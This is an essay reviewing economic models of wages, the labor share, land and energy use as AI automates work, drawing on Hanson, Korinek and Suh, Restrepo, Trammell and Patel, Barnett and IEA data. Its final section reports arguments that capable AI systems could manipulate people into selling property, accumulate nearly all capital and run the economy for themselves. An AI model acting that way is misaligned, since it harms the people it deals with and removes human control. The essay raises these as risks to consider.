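Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which either a person or a computer can fill each job. A computer replaces the person in the job it fills, but the jobs complement one another, so a computer that does one job well makes the people in other jobs more valuable. Computers first take the jobs where people have the smallest advantage, then take others as computers get cheaper.

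While computers do few jobs, wages rise with output per person, much as they have since industry began. Once computers can do nearly any job, an employer won't pay a person more than the cost of a computer that does the same work. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years in Hanson's main example. Economic growth meanwhile jumps from 4.3 percent to 45 percent a year.

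Wages can start falling before the takeover is complete. In another of Hanson's examples, computers go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years, and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, more than doubling over the period. Hanson doesn't give the wage for this case, but by the same formulas it falls by about a quarter over the four years.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes the same turning point as a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can. In their model, production requires many small tasks that complement one another. Machines can do a share φ of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. One machine does as much as one person at any task it can do.

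In one of their examples there are ten machines for each worker, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.2. With one worker and K machines, output and the wage are then

Y = [φ^5/K^4 + (1 − φ)^5]^(−1/4)

w = [(1 − φ) Y]^5

as long as labor is still scarce. These formulas give the following results for K = 10.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
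| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation greatly benefits workers for most of the transition. Each task that machines take over lets people concentrate on the rest, and plentiful machines make those remaining tasks more valuable. Eventually, so few tasks remain that workers crowd into them, and the wage falls by 85 percent while the machines' share of tasks rises by only about eight percentage points. When that share reaches 91 percent, some tasks still require people, but there are enough workers for all of them, so an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

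More machines can postpone the fall. Labor stays scarce as long as

K/L > φ/(1 − φ)

At 80 percent automation, four machines per worker are enough. At 99 percent it takes 99, and at 99.9 percent, 999. If machines can do everything, no number is enough. Korinek and Suh therefore find that wages can rise forever if the supply of hard tasks never runs out and automation reaches them slowly. If machines can do every task within five or 20 years, output grows far faster than today, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.

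They also simulate a sudden burst of automation that leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse at first and recover once investment has caught up. Someone who retired before the recovery would not benefit from it, like the handloom weavers whose pay fell decades before British wages rose.

These models depend on a strong assumption about new work. Korinek and Suh treat new occupations as new combinations of old tasks, so if machines can already do all the tasks in a new job, inventing it doesn't create a need for people. Past workers moved from farms to factories and offices because machines could not do much of the new work. If machines could do it, people would not have new jobs to move to unless customers preferred people or a law reserved some jobs for them. Korinek and Suh suggest priests and judges as possible examples, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing.

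### The cost of replacing a person

In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage stops falling at 1.0, whereas in Hanson's it keeps halving. In both, the wage follows the cost of a machine that could do the person's job, but Hanson lets that cost keep falling. The machines in his model also work with buildings, roads and other capital that doesn't get cheaper as quickly, so each additional machine adds less to output.

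Restrepo sets out the principle most clearly. He assumes that computers can do any work if they have enough compute, meaning computing power, and the equipment to act in the physical world. Suppose a job takes q units of compute, and each unit could add A to output if a firm used it elsewhere. Then no firm will pay a person more than

A × q

to do the job. A person is still worth hiring at or below that wage because their work frees compute for something else.

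Restrepo divides work into two kinds. The economy can't grow indefinitely without bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy. The amount of supplementary work, which may include crafts and hospitality, can stay fixed without limiting growth. Firms eventually use computers for all the bottleneck work, but they may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

In Restrepo's model, people keep those remaining jobs because they do them cheaply. They couldn't charge more than A × q, because a higher wage would make it worthwhile to use compute there too.

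In that model A settles at a constant level, so wages stop growing while output keeps rising with the amount of compute. Labor's share of income goes to zero, but possibly not soon. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21 in 2023. Eight billion brains would perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28. Computing capacity would have to grow between about 100,000-fold and 10 million-fold to match them, which would take roughly 17 to 23 years if it doubled every year. This estimate is rough, since a computer might need many more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

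Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before automation. If they didn't, some of them could withdraw, produce things the old way and earn their former wages. He recognizes that this argument fails if they had to compete with machines for other scarce inputs.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that today's workers are not starting from an economy without automation. This seems right, and the starting point matters a great deal in the table from Korinek and Suh's example. The wage is 1.0 in both the first row and the last, so full automation leaves workers no worse off than they were with no machines, but it cuts pay by 85 percent for someone who starts at the 83 percent stage.

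How suddenly pay falls depends on what is holding automation back. If firms know how to automate a job but compute is scarce, they automate it gradually as compute gets cheaper, and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, a single breakthrough can cut pay for everyone with a particular skill. Restrepo finds that pay can rise or fall when computers become able to do some of the tasks that use a skill, but always falls when they become able to do the last one.

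Thompson and colleagues think automation could be slow. They cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of those tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate may not apply to general-purpose systems, because a firm can spread the cost of such a system over many different jobs.

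### Can the labor share fall to zero?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel accept that capital and labor have been gross complements so far, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. Hammers are worth little without workers to use them, so as owners accumulated more capital, they bid up wages and earned less on each additional hammer. Rising wages and falling returns kept wealthy families from pulling ever further ahead through saving alone.

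They expect this to end when machines can do all work. Robots would then stay useful as they multiplied, because other robots could do the work that now needs people. Labor's share of income would go to zero, and people's incomes would depend almost entirely on what they owned when the change happened and how much they saved afterward. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

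Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a falling labor share is plausible but that a share of zero requires much stronger assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, or the number of machines per worker must grow without limit. Unlimited growth requires that one more machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want. Fast progress makes that harder because it makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, each machine has to earn 33 percent of its price every year.

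Suppose that in the CES example the elasticity is 2 and a machine at first earns 60 percent of its price a year. Its earnings fall as machines multiply, and reach 33 percent when there are 100 times as many machines. Investors then stop adding more. By that point the labor share has dropped from 50 to 9 percent, and the wage is five and a half times what it was. But at this elasticity a machine's earnings never fall below half their starting level. So if machines had earned 70 percent at first, their earnings would never drop to 33 percent, the number of machines would grow forever, and the labor share would approach zero.

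So Albrecht is right that the endpoint doesn't follow from easy substitution alone. But whether labor's share is 9 percent or zero would matter little to someone who owns nothing and whose wage is falling, or to someone whose wage has risen fivefold. Albrecht also goes too far in calling labor "worthless" if machines are perfect substitutes, because labor would still be worth as much as the machine that could replace it. A person's work would become nearly worthless only if that machine cost next to nothing, as it eventually does in Hanson's model.

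In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but doubts the premises about ownership. Trammell and Patel assume that people would still own the machines and that courts would still enforce that ownership, even though AI systems would do all the work and make better decisions. The objection concerns property rather than the value of labor, but it becomes more serious as labor's share of income falls, because people who earn almost nothing from work depend on their property and on governments. Aboriginal Australians and Native Americans found that neither was reliable once more powerful newcomers wanted what they had.

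### Work that people want from people

Some customers might still hire people even if machines did the job equally well. A concert audience wants to see human musicians, and a patient may want to hear a diagnosis from a doctor. The economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that it could grow as machines make other things cheap, just as factories and offices grew when people needed to spend less of their income on food.

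Imas relies on research that attributes more than 75 percent of the shift in spending between farming, manufacturing and services to people wanting different things as they got richer, and less than a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households already spend differently. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, but the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

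A simple calculation shows how powerful such preferences could be. Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), measures a consumer's satisfaction as

10 (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the amount of machine-made goods per person and L the amount of human-made services. These consumers can live well without human services, which add at most 1 to a possible total of 11. They still end up spending nearly everything on them. With L fixed at 1, human services take 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10. People get tired of more machine-made goods so quickly that the goods become almost worthless.

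Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, mainly because inventors keep finding new things to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead people bought cars and phones. If N measures the range of goods that machines can make, satisfaction becomes

N (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

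Human services take 9 percent of spending when N and K are both 10, and 1 percent when both are 100. The outcome depends on whether new products arrive as quickly as machines can multiply old ones, and AI systems would presumably invent products too.

Time is another limit, because a concert takes an evening that the listener can't spend on anything else. If machine-made entertainment became far better than anything available now, people might skip the concert even if tickets were free. Trammell notes that many passengers who prefer driverless taxis wouldn't switch to a human driver even for a free ride.

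Trammell also compares human workers to Coca-Cola Original, which fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other companies developed so many alternatives. The comparison is useful but probably too harsh. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, although the computers play better, and they would hardly accept robot football in place of human football. Trammell concedes that such tastes could last.

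Patel raises a different worry in an interview with Imas and Trammell. In Patel's picture, people who serve one another would spend part of their pay on machine-made goods, while machines would buy nothing from people, so money would drain out of the human economy. But the owners of the machines are people too, and they can also hire waiters and musicians. If machines do all other work, then

labor share = share of income that people consume × share of their consumption that goes to human work

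Suppose owners reinvest so much that people consume only 20 percent of all income, and 30 percent of that spending goes to human work. The labor share of income is then 6 percent. If the share is 60 percent today and output grows 100-fold with the same number of workers, average pay still rises tenfold. Reinvestment seriously reduces what workers earn only if consumption is a tiny part of income. Trammell thinks it might be, because some of the richest people would rather compete over who owns the most than over who has the most servants.

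Pay could also be very unequal, which an average would hide. A few stars might earn most of what people spend on human performers, and the chess audience supports only a small number of professionals. A relational sector that included teachers, nurses and guides could employ far more people.

Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, Forethought reports, and their wages come to less than 0.6 percent. Imas's wider definition of the work people would still want humans to do covers much more of the economy, but today's spending on teaching or nursing is poor evidence for it. People hire nurses partly because no machine can do all of a nurse's work, so their spending doesn't show how much extra they would pay for a human once a machine could.

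Imas has tested the preference more directly by having people bid for art prints. When bidders heard there was only one copy instead of many, the value of a human-made print rose 44 percent and that of an AI-made print rose 21 percent. In the later interview, Imas said that the number of copies made no difference to AI prints, which doesn't match the essay. Either way, the experiment suggests that human work can feel more special. But we can't infer much from a premium on a unique print about demand for ten million human tutors, because they couldn't all be rare.

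Imas also uses Starbucks as an example. The company automated more of its coffee making, decided this was a mistake, and hired more baristas. The chief executive credited hospitality and details such as handwritten notes on cups. But the company also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, and its customers were comparing baristas with today's machines. This example is a small sign of demand for human service, but we can't tell from it what customers would choose if a robot were equally friendly and much cheaper.

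Some demand for human work will probably last, though labor's share of income seems unlikely to stay anywhere near today's level. Imas claims only that the share won't shrink to nothing. Trammell expects it to approach zero but allows that it might settle at a few percent. In a rich enough economy, a few percent could still pay many people well.

### What today's figures can settle

In the 2026 interview, Patel puts the labor share at about 60 percent of income, roughly where it has been for a very long time. Economists disagree about whether it has fallen in recent decades. Imas mentions work that finds no fall when the accounting rules are kept the same, while Trammell's essay cites a study by Joachim Hubmer that finds a decline in the United States. Hubmer also finds that richer people buy more labor-intensive goods, and Imas cites the same study for this pattern. The study supports both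 of them, since it finds that this preference for human work wasn't enough to offset the new uses that businesses found for capital.

Labor's share of income can't show where wages are heading, whether it is steady or falling. In Korinek and Suh's example, workers still receive 91 percent of income when machines can do 80 percent of tasks, shortly before wages collapse. In the CES example, the share falls to 3 percent while wages rise sixteenfold. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at pay itself, and at whether it falls in occupations that machines have just become able to do.

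Imas said in the same interview that the employment rate for people of prime working age was higher than at any time except around 2000. That counts against the idea that AI has already caused mass unemployment. But the rate covers all kinds of work, so it could stay high while office jobs disappeared and the people who had held them took lower-paid work. Something similar happened to American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, when automatic switching replaced them and most found other work, often with lower pay or fewer hours.

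Past automation is also a limited guide, because no industry has yet removed human work from its entire supply chain. Even in American computer and electronics manufacturing, capital receives only about half of the income once the whole supply chain is included, according to Trammell. The other half goes to the people who make the parts, materials and machines.

Tests of what AI systems can do, such as how long a task they can finish, measure progress toward machines that can do the same work as people. They show which jobs a machine might take, and more jobs come within reach as systems finish longer tasks. But wages also depend on what the machine would cost in daily use, how many hard tasks would remain, and whether customers would accept it, none of which these tests measure.

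For decades, computing power multiplied while its price fell even faster, so computing's share of the economy shrank. This happens when people run out of valuable uses for a machine. More recently, Patel says, the H100, a widely used AI chip, has become more expensive to rent than it was three years earlier, although better chips now exist. Better AI models have made each chip more useful. If that continues, the chips' owners will receive a growing share of income. In Restrepo's model, expensive compute raises the most that an employer will pay a person, but a better AI model that needs less compute for the same job lowers it.

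The biggest gap in the evidence concerns what customers want. Imas suggests asking people what they would pay for a service that machines perform entirely, and then for the same service with a human doing one step, such as a doctor who explains the diagnosis. Researchers could repeat this for hundreds of services and see how the answers change with income. Without such data, estimates of the relational sector's future size are mostly guesses.

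## Would a machine economy need the land and energy that people live on?

Farmers kept most of their land beside 19th-century factories because the factories needed little of it. The owners of data centers, robot factories and power plants might want far more. If they bid for farmland, they could make food and housing more expensive just as machines push wages down.

### A higher bid for the same acre

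In an invented example, an acre of farmland yields 3n^(2/3) units of food a year with n workers, and each worker needs 1 unit to live. One more worker adds about 2n^(−1/3) units, so at a wage of 1 unit the farmer hires eight people. They grow 12 units, of which 8 go to wages, leaving up to 4 for rent.

A company now offers the landowner a rent worth 5 units of food for the acre, to build a solar farm that powers machines. To match that, the farmer would have to cut wages to about 0.89, which is less than the workers need to live. So the company gets the acre, and eight people lose their living. The landowner gains 1 unit and has no reason to count the 8 units that went to the workers.

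The farm survives if food becomes expensive enough. Once many acres have gone to machines, food is scarcer, and at 1.25 times the old price the 4 units left after wages are worth 5, provided someone buys them. The farm workers can't, because they already eat everything they earn, but a neighbor who lives on dividends can. Such customers would keep the acre in farming and the eight workers employed. The higher price would hurt anyone in town who has no property and whose pay hasn't risen.

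Better farming helps too. If the same workers can grow 8 percent more food, the farmer can hire more people at the old wage and pay about 25 percent more rent, enough to match the machines' bid. But each time that bid doubles, farming has to become another 26 percent more productive to keep up.

The result also depends on who owns the acre. If the eight workers owned it, they would eat all 12 units, so a rent of 5 would be worth accepting only if they could also earn at least 7 elsewhere. A bid high enough to displace hired workers might therefore not persuade workers who own the land to give it up.

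Machines might also do the farm work. The land would then keep producing food, but people without property would have to buy it with whatever wages they could still earn.

### When machines multiply and land does not

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same argument about the whole economy. Writing for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Barnett assumes that machines can replace people in every kind of work. Output is

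Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1

L is the combined work of people and machines, K is other capital such as buildings and roads, W is land or another fixed factor, and A is the level of technology. If L and K both grow m-fold while W and A stay the same, each worker has less land, and the wage is multiplied by m^(−c).

How far the wage falls depends on c, the share of income that goes to natural resources. Trammell and Patel put that share at about 5 percent worldwide. If c is 0.05, a thousandfold increase in machines and capital lowers the wage by only 29 percent, and technology can cancel the loss by improving 3.5 percent each time machines and capital double.

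This reassuring result comes partly from the form of the equation, which keeps land's share of income at 5 percent no matter how scarce land gets. A CES function lets that share change. In the table, land also starts with 5 percent of income, and machines and capital again grow a thousandfold with no change in technology.

| Elasticity of substitution between land and everything else | Wage, compared with the start | Land share at the end |
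|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 98% |
| 1 | 71% | 5% |
| 2 | 95% | 0.2% |

In the first row, land is so hard to replace that output can never grow more than 20-fold, and landowners end up with nearly everything.

Nobody knows which row would describe a machine economy. The past is mildly encouraging, since Trammell and Patel note that the resource share is much lower than it was in the distant past and shows few signs of rising again. This may be partly because high land prices have led people to invent ways of saving land, such as skyscrapers, as Korinek points out. But Trammell and Patel expect the share to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world, though they think it may stay low for a long time before that.

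Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The argument supports the eventual fall better than it supports these dates. Even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so progress has to slow eventually. But that doesn't show it will slow within a century, and Barnett thinks technology is still far from its limits.

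The 20-year figure seems to rest more on a temporary shortage. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge job. If machines multiply faster than the roads, factories and equipment they work with, wages could fall even with plenty of land. Barnett allows that machines would also help build factories and speed up research, which could raise wages for many years.

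In a Malthusian economy, when the wage falls below subsistence, some workers die of hunger, and the shortage of labor pushes the wage back up. But machines could replace those workers. The wage could then settle at the cost of running a machine, which Barnett expects to be lower than the cost of feeding a person to do the same work.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, is less sure that machines would be the cheaper workers. Human bodies are made of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines need minerals that are getting scarcer. People might therefore keep some jobs that don't take great strength or intelligence. This is possible, but the wages would still have to cover the price of food.

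Restrepo's model has no such collapse, because output eventually grows in proportion to computing power and labor, with nothing in fixed supply to limit it. Its result differs from Barnett's mostly because the model leaves out land.

### How much land would the energy take?

The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 analysis *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts over the year.

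If solar farms supplied all of the data centers' electricity and produced 10 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night and counting the gaps between panels, they would need about 5,500 square kilometers. The 10 watts is a round number, since output is higher in deserts and lower in cloudy countries. The world has about 15 million square kilometers of cropland, based on FAO's figure of 0.19 hectares per person, so the solar farms would take up an area equal to 0.04 percent of the world's cropland. In 1915, American horses and mules ate the crops from nearly 70 times as much land as the solar farms would need.

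The area would have to double 11.4 times to equal the world's cropland. Mistakes in the solar figure hardly matter, because if solar farms produced only half as much, the area would still have to double 10.4 times.

A machine economy would also need energy for robots, mines and factories, so data centers may be too small a starting point. The world used 28,200 terawatt-hours of electricity for all purposes in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. On the same assumption, generating that much would take about 320,000 square kilometers of solar farms, an area equal to 2 percent of cropland. Electricity use could then double only 5.5 times before the solar farms needed as much land as all cropland.

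The next table shows how many years this would take at several growth rates. The first rate is the IEA's forecast for all electricity, as Down To Earth reports it. The next three come from the IEA's figures for data centers, and the last two are hypothetical.

| Growth in energy use | Doubling time | From data centers' use in 2025 | From all electricity use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity, 2026–2030 (3.6% a year) | 20 years | 220 years | 110 years |
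| All data centers, 2025–2030 | 5.2 years | 59 years | 28 years |
| AI-focused data centers, 2025–2030 | 3.2 years | 36 years | 17 years |
| AI-focused data centers, 2025 alone (50%) | 1.7 years | 19 years | 9 years |
| One doubling a year | 1 year | 11 years | 5.5 years |
| One doubling a month | 1 month | 11 months | 5.5 months |

None of these rows is a forecast, and at the faster rates equipment would run short long before land did. But the table shows that today's small footprint is a poor guide to future land use. At one doubling a year, solar farms for data centers would cover an area equal to less than 4 percent of cropland after six and a half years, and equal to all of it less than five years after that.

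Energy use can grow more slowly than output. If output doubles every year while the energy needed per unit of output halves every two years, energy use doubles only every two years. The IEA reports that energy use per AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025. People used AI more, and they used it for tasks such as making video, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

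The energy figures also suggest why a machine's owner might outbid a farmer. The 0.19 hectares of cropland that supply an average person would produce about 19 kilowatts as a solar farm. That is nearly 200 times the energy a person gets from eating 2,000 kilocalories a day, which is about 100 watts. Whether anyone would pay more for the field as a result depends on what electricity is worth and where else it could come from.

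### Other places to put the machines

Cheap alternative sites protect farmland even if the machines are enormously profitable, because no company pays more for a field than the extra cost of building elsewhere. In the one-acre example, if the company could build the same solar farm on free desert land for an extra 3, it would offer at most 3 for the farm, and the farmer could still outbid it with 4.

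There is plenty of other land at first. FAO counts about 130 million square kilometers of land, of which cropland and pasture take up about 48 million. The remaining 82 million, which includes forests, mountains and deserts, is more than five times the area of cropland. But once a machine economy covered an area equal to cropland, it would need only two and a half more doublings to use up that land. The oceans would add another two and a half. If the area it used doubled every year, the remaining land and the oceans together would postpone the conflict by five years.

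Unfarmed land also has people on it. Deserts protected foragers from farmers, but they are excellent places for solar panels.

Machines might avoid places where many people live. Companies now build where they can find skilled workers, but Trammell and Patel argue that robot factories could go to the emptiest parts of the world, and perhaps to international waters or space. Korinek also thinks that high land prices may eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth. This would limit rents on Earth if it became cheap early enough, but if it came only after rents had risen a long way, many people might already have lost their land or their food supply.

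Nuclear power takes up little land, so it could spare farmland much as coal once did. Data center operators' conditional agreements with small-reactor projects grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts in roughly a year, according to Development Docket's *Data Center Electricity Demand Surged 17% in 2025, Will Double by 2030* (2026). Forty-five gigawatts is most of what data centers used on average in 2025, though projects with only conditional agreements are still far from producing power.

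In the long run, nuclear power has a different limit, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A solar farm mostly captures sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but reactors add new heat, as would power beamed down from space. Pueyo warns that waste heat could limit growth even if fusion power works.

Solar farms covering an area equal to all cropland would produce 150 terawatts. If reactors produced that much, the heat would average about 0.3 watts per square meter over the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap roughly 3 watts per square meter, so waste heat would reach the same level after power output doubled a little over three more times. Farmers could then lose their harvests to the heat even if they kept every field. Only machines that stayed in space with their own power supply would avoid the limits on both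 land and heat.

### Data centers and their neighbors

Most current disputes concern the electricity grid. The IEA says that by 2027 a server rack the size of a refrigerator could need as much power at its peak as 65 households, so a building on a few acres can strain the supply of a whole region.

Data centers still use a small share of the world's electricity. In April 2026 the IEA projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of the total. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency raised the figure to about 1,000 in November. Even at the higher figure, data centers would account for only about a tenth of the growth in electricity use that the agency expects by 2030.

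The pressure is much greater where companies want to build. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports from the same November outlook that 93 large AI sites would have a combined capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and that power grids have become a tighter bottleneck than chips. Fifty gigawatts is roughly the United Kingdom's peak demand, according to a Chinese news report, Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). If companies built all the planned data centers in some of the main growth markets, the centers would together need more power than those markets' entire current peak demand.

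A data center can raise its neighbors' electricity bills or lower them. Suppose 10,000 households equally share the $10 million yearly cost of a town's grid, so each pays $1,000. A new data center pays $5 million a year. If serving it adds $3 million a year in equipment costs, each household's bill falls to $800, but if it adds $8 million, the bill rises to $1,300. If the utility takes on the $8 million yearly cost and the data center never opens, each household owes $1,800.

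The IEA likewise expects prices to depend on how much spare supply a region has and how regulators divide the costs. It also warns that operators often ask for a larger connection than they initially need, so the last case in the example is a real risk.

Some American developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning natural gas on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such power worldwide by 2030. This takes some pressure off the grid but puts power plants closer to where people live.

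The IEA reports that communities are opposing data centers as concerns about electricity prices and the environment grow. In 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan to build one in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected another company's project.

Residents can therefore sometimes stop a project on land they don't own, which Highland tenants could not do when landlords cleared them to make room for sheep. This may not be enough to hold back a machine economy as a whole, because a developer who loses in one county can try the next one, or another country. Still, if enough towns refuse, companies have more reason to build in deserts or pay for their own power, which would leave more land and energy for everyone else.

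### Would people keep what they own?

Low wages need not make people poor if they have other income, as Barnett stresses. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because people also earn money from investments and other sources. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company with a stake in automation, so they have an interest in predicting a good outcome. Their reasoning is sound for people who own enough, but many own very little. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1 percent of American households hold 54 percent of publicly traded stock, and the poorer half hold 1 percent.

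Hanson describes such a future, in which computer emulations of particular human brains, called "ems", do most of the work and live in a few dense cities. People live far from these cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments in the em economy. Hanson thinks the institutions that keep peace among the strong could also protect people from theft, as they protect the weak now.

Hanson's growth rate makes it harder to see where the retired people would live. The em economy doubles about once a month and might last a year or two. Two years would be 24 doublings, a 17-million-fold increase. If energy use started at the level of today's data centers, grew as fast as the economy, and came from solar farms, those farms would cover all the world's land after 14 or 15 doublings. The ems would have to become vastly more efficient, find other energy sources, or stop growing their economy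 before then.

Even perfectly secure property might not keep food affordable. Suppose investments return 20 percent a year. A family spends half of its return and reinvests the rest, while a fund reinvests everything. After 50 years, the family is about 117 times as rich as at the start, and the fund is about 9,100 times as rich. The family can buy about 117 times as many of the machine-made goods whose price hasn't changed, but if the price of land has risen as fast as the fund, it can buy only about one seventy-eighth as much land as at the start.

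Pueyo objects to the common claim that even a tiny share of a gigantic economy would be a fortune. A tiny share buys many goods that machines can make in large quantities, but it may buy very little food if farmland is scarce and others want it for something else.

A family that already owns the land it needs doesn't have this problem. The 0.19 hectares of cropland that supply an average person would cost about $2,100 at the 2026 average price for US farm real estate, $4,500 an acre. Shares in machine companies would probably earn more, and Trammell and Patel warn that an ordinary house is a poor investment for an automated economy. But someone worried about the price of food might want both land and shares, because land protects them if shares don't keep up with food prices.

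A government could also tax land and pay the money out to everybody. Trammell and Patel note that the tax wouldn't reduce the amount of land, and landlords can't move land abroad. They think it would raise too little to limit inequality, since it can't take more than the 5 percent or so of income that natural resources earn. But it could still keep people fed, because in an economy 100 times the size of today's, 5 percent of income would be five times today's total. If land became scarcer and earned a larger share of income, the tax could raise more just when people needed it. The government would have to pay the money out or exempt homes, though, because a tax based on what machines would pay for a plot could drive out the family living there.

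All these protections depend on somebody enforcing them. Trammell and Patel treat secure property as given and worry mainly about inequality. Kulveit, an AI researcher, argues in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that this assumes away the main question. A property right is often a row in a database that a state or a company runs, and it lasts only as long as somebody powerful enough is willing to defend it. Totalitarian and colonial governments have shown how quickly such rights can be lost.

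People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. Kulveit compares people among much more capable AI systems to five-year-olds among adults, who can easily change a child's mind or talk the child into a bad trade. The law protects children from some of this, and adults might need similar protection from AI systems. Without it, many people might sell their land willingly and regret it later, as some Native American owners did after allotment.

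The new owners might not be human. A critic who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence step by step, expects AI systems to end up with nearly all capital. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the critic argues that fast change keeps creating new kinds of capital and that AI systems would know better than people which ones to buy. Pueyo suggests another route, in which firms that pay nothing to human owners could outgrow those that pay dividends because they can reinvest more. In either case, the machines bidding for the acre would be spending their own money. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, describes an economy that could be run entirely by and for machines.

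Hanson's point about institutions is the best reply to these doubts, but it is incomplete. Powerful groups need courts and contracts among themselves. Australian colonists had both and still took Aboriginal land, because their courts could exclude Aboriginal people without endangering any colonist's title. People would be safer if pensioners, companies and AI systems all held the same kinds of shares under the same rules, so that nobody could cancel one group's claims without casting doubt on the rest.

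One commenter on *On owning galaxies* argues that lasting property rights are one of many possible outcomes. The commenter reasons that AI systems might keep following the rules their developers intended, as they do now, and that companies have little reason to build systems that would redistribute everyone's wealth. This is plausible for the first years of a machine economy, but less so for later years, when governments and companies might rewrite the rules.

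Kulveit's numbers don't settle the question either, because they treat a forecast's assumptions as independent. The essay imagines ten assumptions, any of which could overturn the forecast if wrong. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the forecast holds in only 0.6 percent of cases. But a government that still answers to its voters would make several of the assumptions more likely at once, including secure property, fair courts and taxes on land.

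Governments have so far had practical reasons to answer to their people, because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that machines that replace labor weaken those reasons and entrench whoever already holds power. Trammell and Patel reply that people could keep political power without being useful in production, because the ability to cause destruction can also give them power. The critic from *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that a state run by machines would have less to fear from such threats and more reason to keep dangerous people under control. That seems right, so threatening destruction would be a poor way to protect a farm or a pension. Voters who want legal limits on what machines and their owners can buy would do better to get them passed while governments still depend on people's work and taxes.
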